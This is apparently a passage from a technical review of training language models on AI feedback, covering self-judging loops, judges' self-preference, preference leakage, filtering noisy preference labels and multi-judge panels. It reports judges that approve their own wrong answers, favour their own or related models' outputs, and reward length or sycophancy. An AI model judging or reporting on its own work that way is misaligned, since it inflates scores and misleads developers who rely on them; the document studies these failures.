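To avoid using a separate judge, some developers have the student score its own answers, train on the results and repeat. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on GSM8K, school mathematics problems with known solutions. Qwen3 4B had to answer without showing its working, which kept its accuracy low. It then judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and DPO trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

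After self-training, the original judge approved 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a smaller test with five rounds, approval remained near 90% and accuracy hardly changed. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the known solution, approval didn't inflate and accuracy rose by three percentage points, so the problem came from the judge's verdicts rather than from DPO.

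How far approval can exceed accuracy depends on how often the student is wrong. Let $A$ be its accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

$$\text{approval}-A=(1-A)\,f-A\,m\ \le\ 1-A$$

If a student is right 20% of the time, its judge can overestimate its accuracy by up to 80 points. When Zhou let the model write out its reasoning, it started at 84% accuracy, and the judge overestimated it by only nine points after training. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions where the model was 89% accurate, the judge slightly underestimated it. Self-judging is therefore riskiest on tasks the model can't yet do, where developers most want it to improve.

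Requiring the judge to commit to its own solution before using the student's answer cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1.2%. Training on these verdicts didn't create the gap. The method relies on checking whether two final answers match, so it doesn't carry over directly to essays or advice.

Self-judging can also work. In *RLSR* (2025), Qwen 2.5 7B judged its own solutions to simple integrals and kept improving, although it wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected about 10% of answers. The share of wrong solutions it accepted rose slowly during training. Zhou's judge accepted 65% of wrong answers even before training, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

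*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that accepting wrong answers does more damage than rejecting right ones. Accepting a wrong answer reinforces a mistake, while rejecting a right one only weakens the training signal toward correct answers. The errors also accumulated during training, and rewards tended to follow the student's confidence, so confident mistakes were especially likely to be rewarded.

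Other biases can also grow from round to round. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which political bias and models' preference for their own answers increased. Biases don't always grow, though. In Magistrali and colleagues' experiments, a second round of DPO weakened the hidden animal preferences.

### Do judges prefer their own answers?

A judge that favours its own writing distorts both the labels a student learns from and the tests of whether the student has improved. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as rating one's own text above other text that people consider equally good. It found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.

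A judge that often picks its own answers may do so because they are better, rather than because it is biased. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but mostly when those answers were right. The harmful cases were concentrated on questions the judge had answered wrongly, and longer reasoning before the verdict reduced them.

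Even in those cases, the judge may be picking its own answer by chance rather than out of favouritism, because a judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. Self-preference is then how much more often the judge picks its own inferior answer than the other model's.

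On a set of open-ended requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of winning on average, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty about which answer was better accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant after accounting for it.

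Some judges still showed a real bias. Among Qwen 2.5 models on the same requests, the three smallest showed none, but the bias rose from 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 11.9 at 32 billion.

The direction of self-preference also varies between judges. In *UDA* (2025), judges' ratings of their own answers on Arena-Hard ranged from 38% below other judges' ratings to 90% above them. Judges can also favour related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) compared four Qwen-based judges that handle both images and text, and found positive scores for bias towards another of the four in nine of the twelve pairings.

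### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a student trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines preference leakage as the resulting inflation of the student's score. The judge and the model that supplied the data can be the same model, one can descend from the other, or both can belong to the same family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. They then had two of the large models each compare the student trained on its own answers with the student trained on the other's.

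The leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If each judge gave its own student 62% of the wins and the other student 38%, the score would be about 24%. If the judges were unbiased and agreed on each student's win rate, the score would be zero.

| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage score |
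|---|---|
| Same model, which wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| Source was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, older versions as judges | 2.8% |
| Same model, which only supplied DPO labels | 5.2% |

These figures are for Mistral students judged by GPT and Gemini models. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage (−0.1%) when they judged each other's students.

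The last row matters most for AI feedback. When the large models only chose between two answers to each prompt, leakage was less than a quarter of what it was when they wrote the answers. This fits the evidence on hidden traits, which also passed more through written text than through verdicts. But many pipelines use one model to both write and judge the answers, and their students could pick up its style from the answers even if the labels leaked little.

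The judges were poor at recognising their own students' writing, with accuracy between 30% and 53%. A small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so their answers did differ in detectable ways. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting had a similar effect.

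Developers can reduce the bias by adjusting a judge's scores using a separate set of examples. On pairs that people had labelled, this cut GPT-4's bias towards related students from 17.8 points to 7.3. Changing the prompt to counter the bias didn't help.

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) looked for such favouritism in a narrower setting and didn't find it. Five judges scored two small models trained to coach dental hygiene students, and none met the researchers' criterion for favouring its own family or the source of its training data. No dental expert had graded the answers, so the scores could still be wrong in ways that all the judges shared.

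### How much of the gain came from the feedback?

Many early open models imitated GPT-3.5's answers during SFT and then learned from GPT-4's preferences. Their improvement in the second stage looked like a success for AI feedback. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked how much of that improvement came from switching to a stronger teacher in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*.

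They compared training recipes on the same prompts, taken from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In the usual recipe, the student imitated GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts and learned from GPT-4's preferences on the rest with DPO. For most of the models tested, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, by more than ten percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But students that imitated GPT-4 on all the prompts did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the imitation data and the preferences, the preference stage added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

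The researchers attribute this to a weak student giving the teacher no good answers to choose from. Ranking mediocre answers can make the student write the best of them more often, while imitating the teacher shows it better ones. In their simulation of a choice among 100 actions, a student that started around the 40th percentile improved through preferences but still did worse than one that copied a teacher at around the 80th.

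In this comparison, GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the final contest, using the same prompt. The researchers expected that to favour preference training. Li and colleagues' later results suggest the opposite, because a judge's bias towards students that imitated it was more than four times its bias towards students that learned only from its labels. GPT-4 may therefore have overrated the students that imitated it. These experiments don't show how much of imitation's advantage would remain with an unrelated judge.

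Preference training can still help despite this result. Lee and colleagues' human evaluators preferred students trained on AI feedback to their SFT versions, and in Geng and colleagues' experiments, preference training helped where imitating the same answers did harm. But the result does mean that a fair test of AI feedback needs a comparison with a student that imitated the strongest model involved.

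### What an independent check needs

An independent check measures the trained student's answers against a standard not used in training. For example, people can compare the student's answers with those of its SFT version without knowing which model wrote which. Human evaluation is expensive, and length or a confident tone can sway people too.

When a program can verify a task's answers, scoring the student doesn't depend on taste. Zhou's test used such tasks, and the known solutions were never shown to the judge or used as a reward. But these tasks cover mathematics and code much better than advice or essays, and a student could improve on them while getting worse at everything else.

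The cheapest option is another judge model, which should not be the teacher, the generator, or a descendant of either, and should preferably come from a different family. Developers often can't confirm that a judge is unrelated, because most companies don't disclose what their models were trained on.

Even an unrelated judge can share the teacher's weaknesses. After Zhou's student trained on its own verdicts, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 57% of the student's wrong answers, up from 48%, and Gemma 3 12B accepted 92%, up from 76%. GPT-4.1 failed similarly in the Meta and Yale study when it gave the Llama student high scores. A model judge should therefore be checked against people or known answers at least occasionally, and somebody should read a sample of what the student writes.

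The check should be repeated during training, because quality may peak long before the judge's score does. Even a small check can catch a collapse in quality. In Zhou's test of an 8-billion-parameter student, 128 questions were enough to reveal a 62-point gap between the judge's approval and the student's accuracy. Detecting smaller differences requires larger samples. A win rate from 400 comparisons has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and reducing that to two takes about 2,400 comparisons.

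## Does removing doubtful comparisons help?

Developers can leave a pair out of training if they distrust the teacher's label for it. They rarely know the correct labels, so they look for signs that a label is unreliable.

A swap filter shows the judge each pair in both orders and keeps the pair only if the same answer wins both times. It would discard about a fifth of the PRIMEAPE judges' labels. A margin filter keeps a pair only if the judge's scores for the two answers differ by more than a threshold, because a small difference could easily reverse on a second run. A second-model filter scores both answers with a separate reward model and drops the pair if the answer the judge rejected scores higher.

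Label-error detectors such as the open-source program Cleanlab check a dataset's labels using models trained on the same dataset. Developers train a model on part of the data and have it predict the labels of the rest, then repeat this with different parts held out until every label has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. Cleanlab flags a label when the prediction contradicts it with enough confidence.

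In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab on five public datasets. It flagged 6.09% of UltraFeedback (5,957 of 97,816 samples), 3.58% of HelpSteer and 39% of HH-RLHF. These figures are not flip rates. Their method rates answers one at a time, but an answer in HH-RLHF is good or bad only in comparison with its partner. Such labels are hard to predict from a single answer, which probably explains much of the 39%.

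Filters can also differ widely in how much of the same dataset they flag. Djuhera and colleagues used a reward model whose rankings differed from the labels on 20% to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs, several times the share of samples that Cleanlab flagged.

### When a pair is worth removing

Removing a correct label wastes information. By the earlier rule, $N$ labels with flip rate $\varepsilon$ are worth about $N(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ correct ones. This is the square of the lead of right labels over wrong ones, divided by the number of pairs. Suppose a filter picks out a small group of $n$ pairs, of which a share $e$ are mislabelled. Removing them takes $n(1-2e)$ from the lead and $n$ from the number of pairs, which is an improvement only if

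$$e>\frac{1+2\varepsilon}{4}$$

For removal to help in a dataset with 20% random errors, more than 35% of the discarded labels must be wrong. If more than half are wrong, reversing them helps more than removing them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a case where reversal helped, though with reward models rather than students. Training on 12 million extra unfiltered pairs produced no improvement over the initial reward model, but it helped to take the pairs that had failed both human and model checks, reverse their labels, and add them back to the filtered data.

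Removing doubtful comparisons sometimes barely improves the remaining labels. Galatolo and Beloucif found that dropping the pairs with the lowest probe confidence raised the probe's accuracy only marginally, so they kept every pair.

### Errors that pass through

These filters work best on labels that are inconsistent. A judge that always prefers longer answers is consistent, so its mistakes tend to pass.

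Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs and gets 200 wrong, 100 through random mistakes and 100 by picking a longer but worse answer. Suppose also that 90 of the random errors and 10 of the length-biased ones depend on the order of the answers. Order-dependent verdicts are right about half the time by luck, so about 100 correct labels also depend on the order. A swap filter removes all 200 order-dependent pairs.

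| | Before | After the swap filter |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,000 | 800 |
| Correct labels | 800 | 700 |
| Random errors | 100 | 10 |
| Errors favouring the longer answer | 100 | 90 |
| Flip rate | 20% | 12.5% |
| Longer answer wins | 60% | 61% |
| Reward bonus for length | 0.41 | 0.46 |

The last two rows assume that the longer answer is truly better in half of the pairs, both before and after filtering. The filter works as intended, since half of the discarded labels were wrong. However, the length bias becomes slightly stronger, because the filter removes a fifth of the pairs but only a tenth of the biased errors.

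A second model with the same bias would make this worse. It would agree with the 90 biased errors and might disagree with correct labels where the shorter answer won. If it disagreed with only 31 of the 310 labels favoring the shorter answer, the longer answer would win 64% of the remaining pairs, and the bonus would rise to 0.56. Shared errors are likely, since the best PRIMEAPE judges often made mistakes on the same comparisons.

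A margin filter can strengthen a bias even when every label is correct. Suppose a judge adds half a point to the longer answer's score. If the longer answer is one point better, the scores differ by 1.5 points, but if the shorter answer is one point better, they differ by 0.5. A threshold of one point keeps the first pair and drops the second, which would have taught the student that a short answer can be better.

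Label-error detectors have a similar weakness. The model that predicts the labels learns any bias they share, so a correct label that goes against the bias can look like an error.

### Tracing errors from a trusted sample

Influence functions can find consistent errors, provided developers have a small set of labels they trust. The method estimates how the loss on that trusted set would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

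$$\mathcal I(d)=-\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(d)$$

Here $\nabla\ell(d)$ is the gradient of the loss on training pair $d$, which determines how that pair changes the model's weights. $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive score means giving the pair more weight in training would make the model worse on the trusted labels.

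Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence scores could find labelling errors in the training data of reward models built from Llama 3 8B. They took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. In a second experiment, they reversed 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers. They computed the scores using a trusted set for each experiment. The set for length had 2,629 pairs whose chosen answers were short and helpful, and the set for sycophancy had 171 pairs whose chosen answers were helpful and objective. Influence scores found the reversed labels better than GPT-4o or standard outlier detectors did.

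In this calculation, each pair's gradient takes up 160 megabytes, or 2.4 terabytes for the whole training set. The researchers compressed each gradient to 256 kilobytes, which reduces the total to about 4 gigabytes.

In the original dataset, without planted errors, people judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled. By the formula above, that rate justifies removing the flagged pairs but not reversing their labels. However, people often disagree about this dataset, so they would also dispute many labels chosen at random.

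The trusted set determines which bias the method can find. With a set of concise answers, the method finds length bias but may miss sycophancy, so developers still have to know what to look for. Removing the worst pairs may also do little when each pair contributes only slightly to a bias, as happened with Olmo 3's sycophancy.

### Students trained on filtered data

Djuhera and colleagues trained two students with DPO on five open datasets, once on all the pairs and once without the pairs that a separate reward model ranked differently. The table shows the average score on 14 benchmarks.

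| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B: all pairs | Filtered | Qwen 2.5 7B: all pairs | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

The average benchmark score rose in all ten cases, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Chance could explain any one of these gains but is unlikely to explain all ten. Individual benchmark scores rose in 123 of 140 comparisons. The filter removed 20% to 30% of the pairs from every dataset except the code one, or roughly 55,000 to 82,000 of the 272,898 pairs in TuluDPO.

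The gains were uneven across tests. For Llama trained on UltraFeedback, more than half of the total gain came from one coding test and TruthfulQA. For Qwen trained on TuluDPO, about half came from one mathematics test.

Most of these benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so a bias shared by the filter and the evaluator can't explain the gains. But they barely test whether the students became more long-winded or sycophantic, which is how a consistent bias would show up.

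The reward model was less independent than the researchers suggest. Its training data included UltraFeedback, which is also part of TuluDPO, so it had already learned from GPT-4's labels and could share some of GPT-4's biases.

The same filter did badly when Djuhera and colleagues applied it, with no other selection, to all five datasets pooled. Llama averaged 51.74, below the 53.96 it reached on unfiltered TuluDPO, and scored 13.8 instead of 22.7 on the harder of two mathematics tests.

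Their final dataset, UltraMix, combined the reward-model check with other rules. It kept prompts that another model rated good or excellent, dropped the easiest ones, and required the chosen answer to score fairly well for its dataset. Llama trained on this first version averaged 54.16. The researchers then found that it contained too few requests for information and reasoning. Adding 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, then 3,000 pairs for the underrepresented tasks, raised the average to 56.04. Those 20,000 pairs helped more than removing the disputed pairs from TuluDPO had.

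UltraMix scored only 52.86 without the reward-model check, so the check mattered too. But a filter also changes the mix of tasks, and that can have a larger effect than cleaner labels.

A margin filter did worse than the agreement check. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, the margin filter kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest reward gaps, and both students' scores fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points on two groups of benchmarks. The agreement check, which dropped only the pairs in which the reward model preferred the rejected answer, raised those scores by 0.3 to 0.5 points. The margin filter probably removed much more data, which could explain some of the difference.

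### Keeping 3% of the answers

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a far stricter filter, called DMAPO. The student, Mistral 7B, wrote four answers to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of Qwen3-8B then each scored every answer from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could subtract up to 0.15 from each score.

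An answer counted as good if all three scores were at least 7, and as bad if all three were at most 4. Their variance also had to be below 2.5. Only 1,871 of 54,236 answers (3.45%) met these criteria. The student learned from them through KTO, which uses single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs.

| Mistral 7B trained on | Examples | MT-Bench score (out of 10) | Precise instructions followed |
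|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 7.41 | 52.7% |
| Random answers | 1,871 | 7.10 | 52.8% |
| Answers filtered without the variance limit | 4,297 | 7.24 | 53.6% |
| Fully filtered answers | 1,871 | 7.50 | 57.3% |

The random sample shows that the gain didn't come just from using less data. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, which weren't used for the filtering, also preferred this student's answers to those of students trained by other methods on 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback pairs.

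With Llama 3.1 8B, the results were mixed. The filter kept a similar share of answers. Llama's MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.80, though other training methods lowered it further, and its score for following precise instructions rose from 58.5% to 59.2%. Mistral's score on MT-Bench's mathematics questions fell from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness evaluator penalised long derivations and that few mathematics prompts passed the filter.

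Some of the figures are puzzling. Three scores between 7 and 10 can have a variance of at most 3, so a limit of 2.5 should exclude few examples. Yet removing the limit more than doubled the number of examples. Leaving out the fourth evaluator's small penalties added only 172 examples but lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.26, nearly three times the gain over the original model. Results that change this much only weakly support differences of a tenth of a point.

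With Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator, 71% to 75% of the selected answers matched the original selection, and the students did almost as well. This is some evidence that the results don't depend on one model's preferences, though the evaluators could share a bias. The filter saved no computing time overall. Training took 0.6 of the 13.8 GPU-hours, and generating and judging the answers took most of the rest.

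### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers can choose which pairs to label instead of labelling every pair and discarding some. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing them. For each prompt, 30 open models write answers, and a reward model predicts each answer's score and the uncertainty of that prediction. A selection rule then picks two answers, a judge labels the pair, and the reward model learns from the new labels before the next batch.

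One rule, DeltaUCB, picks the two answers with the largest plausible difference in quality, which is the gap between the most optimistic estimate for one and the most pessimistic estimate for the other. InfoMax picks the comparison whose outcome is most uncertain. The table shows gains in percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter student trained with DPO, averaged over four benchmarks, and for a separate reward model trained on the same pairs.

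| Rule for choosing two answers | Student | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Largest plausible difference (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Always Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, without a judge | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DeltaUCB or a similar rule produced a better student than training on 60,000 pairs chosen at random. Reward models needed about 40,000 well-chosen pairs to perform as well as those trained on the full unselected dataset.

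Much of the student's gain was on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. DeltaUCB raised that score by 28 points, compared with 8 for random pairs. On tasks where a program checks the answers, DeltaUCB raised the mathematics score by 4.0 points, compared with 2.4 for random pairs, and the score for following precise instructions by 2.5 points, compared with 2.8.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the failure of the margin filter on HelpSteer3, because ActiveUltraFeedback finds a large difference among 30 answers to the same prompt and so can keep every prompt. A margin filter has only two answers to each prompt, and drops the prompt if they are close.

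For DPO students, seeking out uncertain comparisons was worse than choosing at random, which is some evidence that filters don't throw away the most useful pairs. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that two similarly strong answers give too little contrast to learn from. The judge is also more likely to mislabel such pairs. A close comparison could still teach a student something that an obvious one can't, such as why one correct proof is clearer than another.

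Reward models trained on uncertain pairs did about as well as those trained on random pairs, so close comparisons were less of a handicap for them. A reward model may need close comparisons later, when it has to rank several good answers from an improving student.

Discarding close comparisons can also strengthen a length bias. Galatolo and Beloucif found that their probe's errors on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback were concentrated in pairs of responses with similar lengths. Removing those pairs would increase the share of comparisons in which length and quality are hard to separate.

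### Does giving doubtful pairs less weight work better?

Developers can also keep doubtful pairs but give them less weight. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) tested this on six preference datasets, with weights based on signals such as agreement between judges, the annotator's English proficiency, or the number of people who had reviewed a label. On four datasets, the best signal changed the log loss (the average penalty for giving the observed label a low probability) by no more than 0.0002, a negligible change. Weighting made predictions worse on UltraFeedback and on an older collection of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models.

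This experiment tested estimation and did not train any students. It appears to have estimated the overall strength of the models that wrote the answers (6 in MT-Bench and 17 in UltraFeedback). With thousands of comparisons and so few numbers to estimate, random errors largely average out, so weighting can improve little. A student has billions of parameters and can memorise individual mistakes, so removing or down-weighting those mistakes might matter more in training.

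Log loss also measures how well a method predicts the labels as they are. If the test labels contain the teacher's bias, a method that removed the bias would score worse. The result on UltraFeedback therefore doesn't show that weighting would harm a student.

The paper's title refers to a different experiment, in which calibrating a whole panel of judges gave better probabilities than keeping only the most accurate ones. On JudgeBench, the panel was right on 74% of pairs before calibration. Its log loss afterwards was 0.016, which is possible only if it was then right on at least 97%. A simple calibration curve can't normally correct so many wrong verdicts, so this result needs an explanation. The curve could do it if the data almost always recorded the correct answer as, say, answer A, because it could then fit that pattern without relying on the judges' verdicts.

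Evidence from trained students is more favourable to weighting. Afzali and colleagues got better students by giving doubtful pairs less weight than they did by dropping them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that gives full weight to labels that match the model's own ranking and adjusts only those that don't. A student trained this way, with 10% to 30% of labels deliberately flipped, gave answers that won against those of a student trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. Correcting the flipped labels can't fully explain this result, because the other student's data had none. The method may also have reduced the effect of mistakes in the original labels, or of pairs that were hard to fit.

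The same paper gives a limit for any method that has only one label per pair. Among $n$ comparisons, such a method can reliably identify flipped labels only where the true reward gap is larger than about $\log n$. Under Bradley–Terry, the worse answer sometimes wins even when the teacher makes no error, with a probability of roughly $e^{-\text{gap}}$. With 10,000 pairs, the gap must exceed about 9.2 before that probability falls below one in 10,000. For closer pairs, one label isn't enough to tell whether a surprising result is a mistake or one of these chance wins.

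## Do panels of judges give better labels than one judge?

Developers who distrust a single judge can ask several and train on the majority verdict. The case for doing so goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. His jury theorem of 1785 concerns voters who are each right more than half the time and who make their mistakes independently. A majority of such voters is right more often than one voter alone, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number $k$ of judges, each right with probability $p$,

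$$P(\text{majority right})=\sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{k-i}$$

If each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three judges, 90% with nine, and 98% with 25. Voting lowers accuracy when judges are usually wrong. If each of nine judges is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time. This could happen on pairs designed to mislead, such as those in JudgeBench, where six of the 14 judges in the earlier test of overconfidence scored below 50%.

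### Three small judges against GPT-4

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). In one set of tests, the judges decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. The table shows their agreement with human annotators as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

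| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost about an eighth as much, but little of that advantage came from pooling the votes. On Natural Questions, each small model on the panel beat GPT-4 on its own, and the panel scored only 0.014 higher than the best of them. On HotpotQA, Haiku alone scored higher than the panel. GPT-4's weak result also depended on the prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

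Pooling helped more when the judges ranked chat models. The panel's ranking correlated at 0.778 with the public's ranking on Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.730 for the best small judge and 0.667 for GPT-4. The panel also reduced the effect of a judge favouring its own answers, because each judge had only a third of the vote. On one dataset, every model's score was furthest above the human score when the model judged itself.

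### Nine judges, about two votes

Condorcet's theorem assumes that judges make mistakes independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, depart from that assumption. Two datasets tested language inference, where the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, they chose the likelier of two explanations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset, each labeled by 100 people, and treated the most common label as correct.

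Kohli then computed the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. A correlation of 0 means one judge's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 means they always fail on the same items. On the first dataset, MNLI, the average correlation $\phi$ was 0.391.

To convert this into a number of votes, suppose that each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $k$ judges then has an error variance of $\sigma^2\,(1+(k-1)\phi)/k$. Independent judges would achieve the same variance with a panel of size

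$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.18$$

This is the number of effective votes. At the same correlation, adding more judges could not raise it above $1/0.391\approx 2.56$. Five of the nine judges already provided 1.96 effective votes on average.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
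| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three tasks. RewardBench is the only preference task, so its labels are the closest to those used in AI feedback. There, the panel made 73 mistakes in 1,000 pairs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone made 45.

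On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong about the same 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one judge dissented. Unanimity is therefore useful evidence that a label is correct, but much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges would be.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.389 between judges from different families and about 0.44 between judges from the same family. The most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.603. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the average correlation to 0.456.

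Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, an average of about 35% of people had chosen the same answer as the panel. Similarly, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that with numerical scores, noise in the standard looks like an error that all the judges share. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. By the same measure, ten people drawn at random provided between 4.0 and 5.8.

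The comparison with the best judge is also limited, because Kohli needed the correct answers to identify that judge. A developer would need a labelled sample to do the same.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the measurement with 32 judges on the same three language-inference datasets and again found about two effective votes. They also compared the judges' split on each item with the split among 100 people, and found that the 32 judges reproduced human opinion about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. A developer who turns a 20-to-12 vote into a soft label of 62.5% should therefore not treat that label as the result of polling 32 people.

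A panel's accuracy depended on which judges it included as well as how many. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The best replacements swapped strong judges that duplicated one another for judges ranked 15th or lower. These changes raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made the errors more varied. The researchers chose and scored these panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

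### Modelling the errors that judges share

A majority vote counts every judge equally. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

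Two other methods explicitly model the dependence between judges. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each score as a mixture of the answer's quality and hidden influences, such as length, that affect several judges at once. These influences change how the judges' scores correlate.

CARE estimates how closely each pair of judges is related after accounting for all the others. It splits these relationships into links between particular judges and a few factors that affect many judges. It then assumes that the strongest shared factor is quality and weights each judge by how closely it follows that factor. A second version sorts the judges into three groups whose remaining errors look independent and uses the pattern across the groups to separate quality from the other factors.

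Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small models. On UltraFeedback, CARE's average error was 0.623 points, which is 27% lower than with a majority vote (0.851) but only 9% lower than with a plain average (0.686). On pairs from Chatbot Arena, CARE was 58.0% accurate, compared with 55.1% for a plain average.

Results also depended on the version of CARE. On SHP, a collection of preferences between Reddit comments, one version was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, while a plain average was right 63.4%.

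Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, adapt a model that physicists use for magnets. In a yes-or-no task, let $J_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ votes yes and 0 otherwise. The method computes

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid J)}{P(\text{no}\mid J)}=b_0+\sum_j a_jJ_j+\sum_{j<k}b_{jk}J_jJ_k$$

The weight $a_j$ measures how much a yes from judge $j$ counts, and $b_{jk}$ adjusts for judges $j$ and $k$ both voting yes. If they are especially likely to both vote yes when the right answer is no, $b_{jk}$ is negative and their agreement counts for less. The method estimates all these numbers without correct labels by alternately guessing the labels and refitting the model.

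In theory, agreement among judges can carry information that their individual votes lack. Suppose each judge votes yes half the time, whatever the right answer, but the judges mostly agree with one another when the right answer is yes and don't when it is no. A majority vote is then useless, but with enough judges, their level of agreement reveals the answer almost every time.

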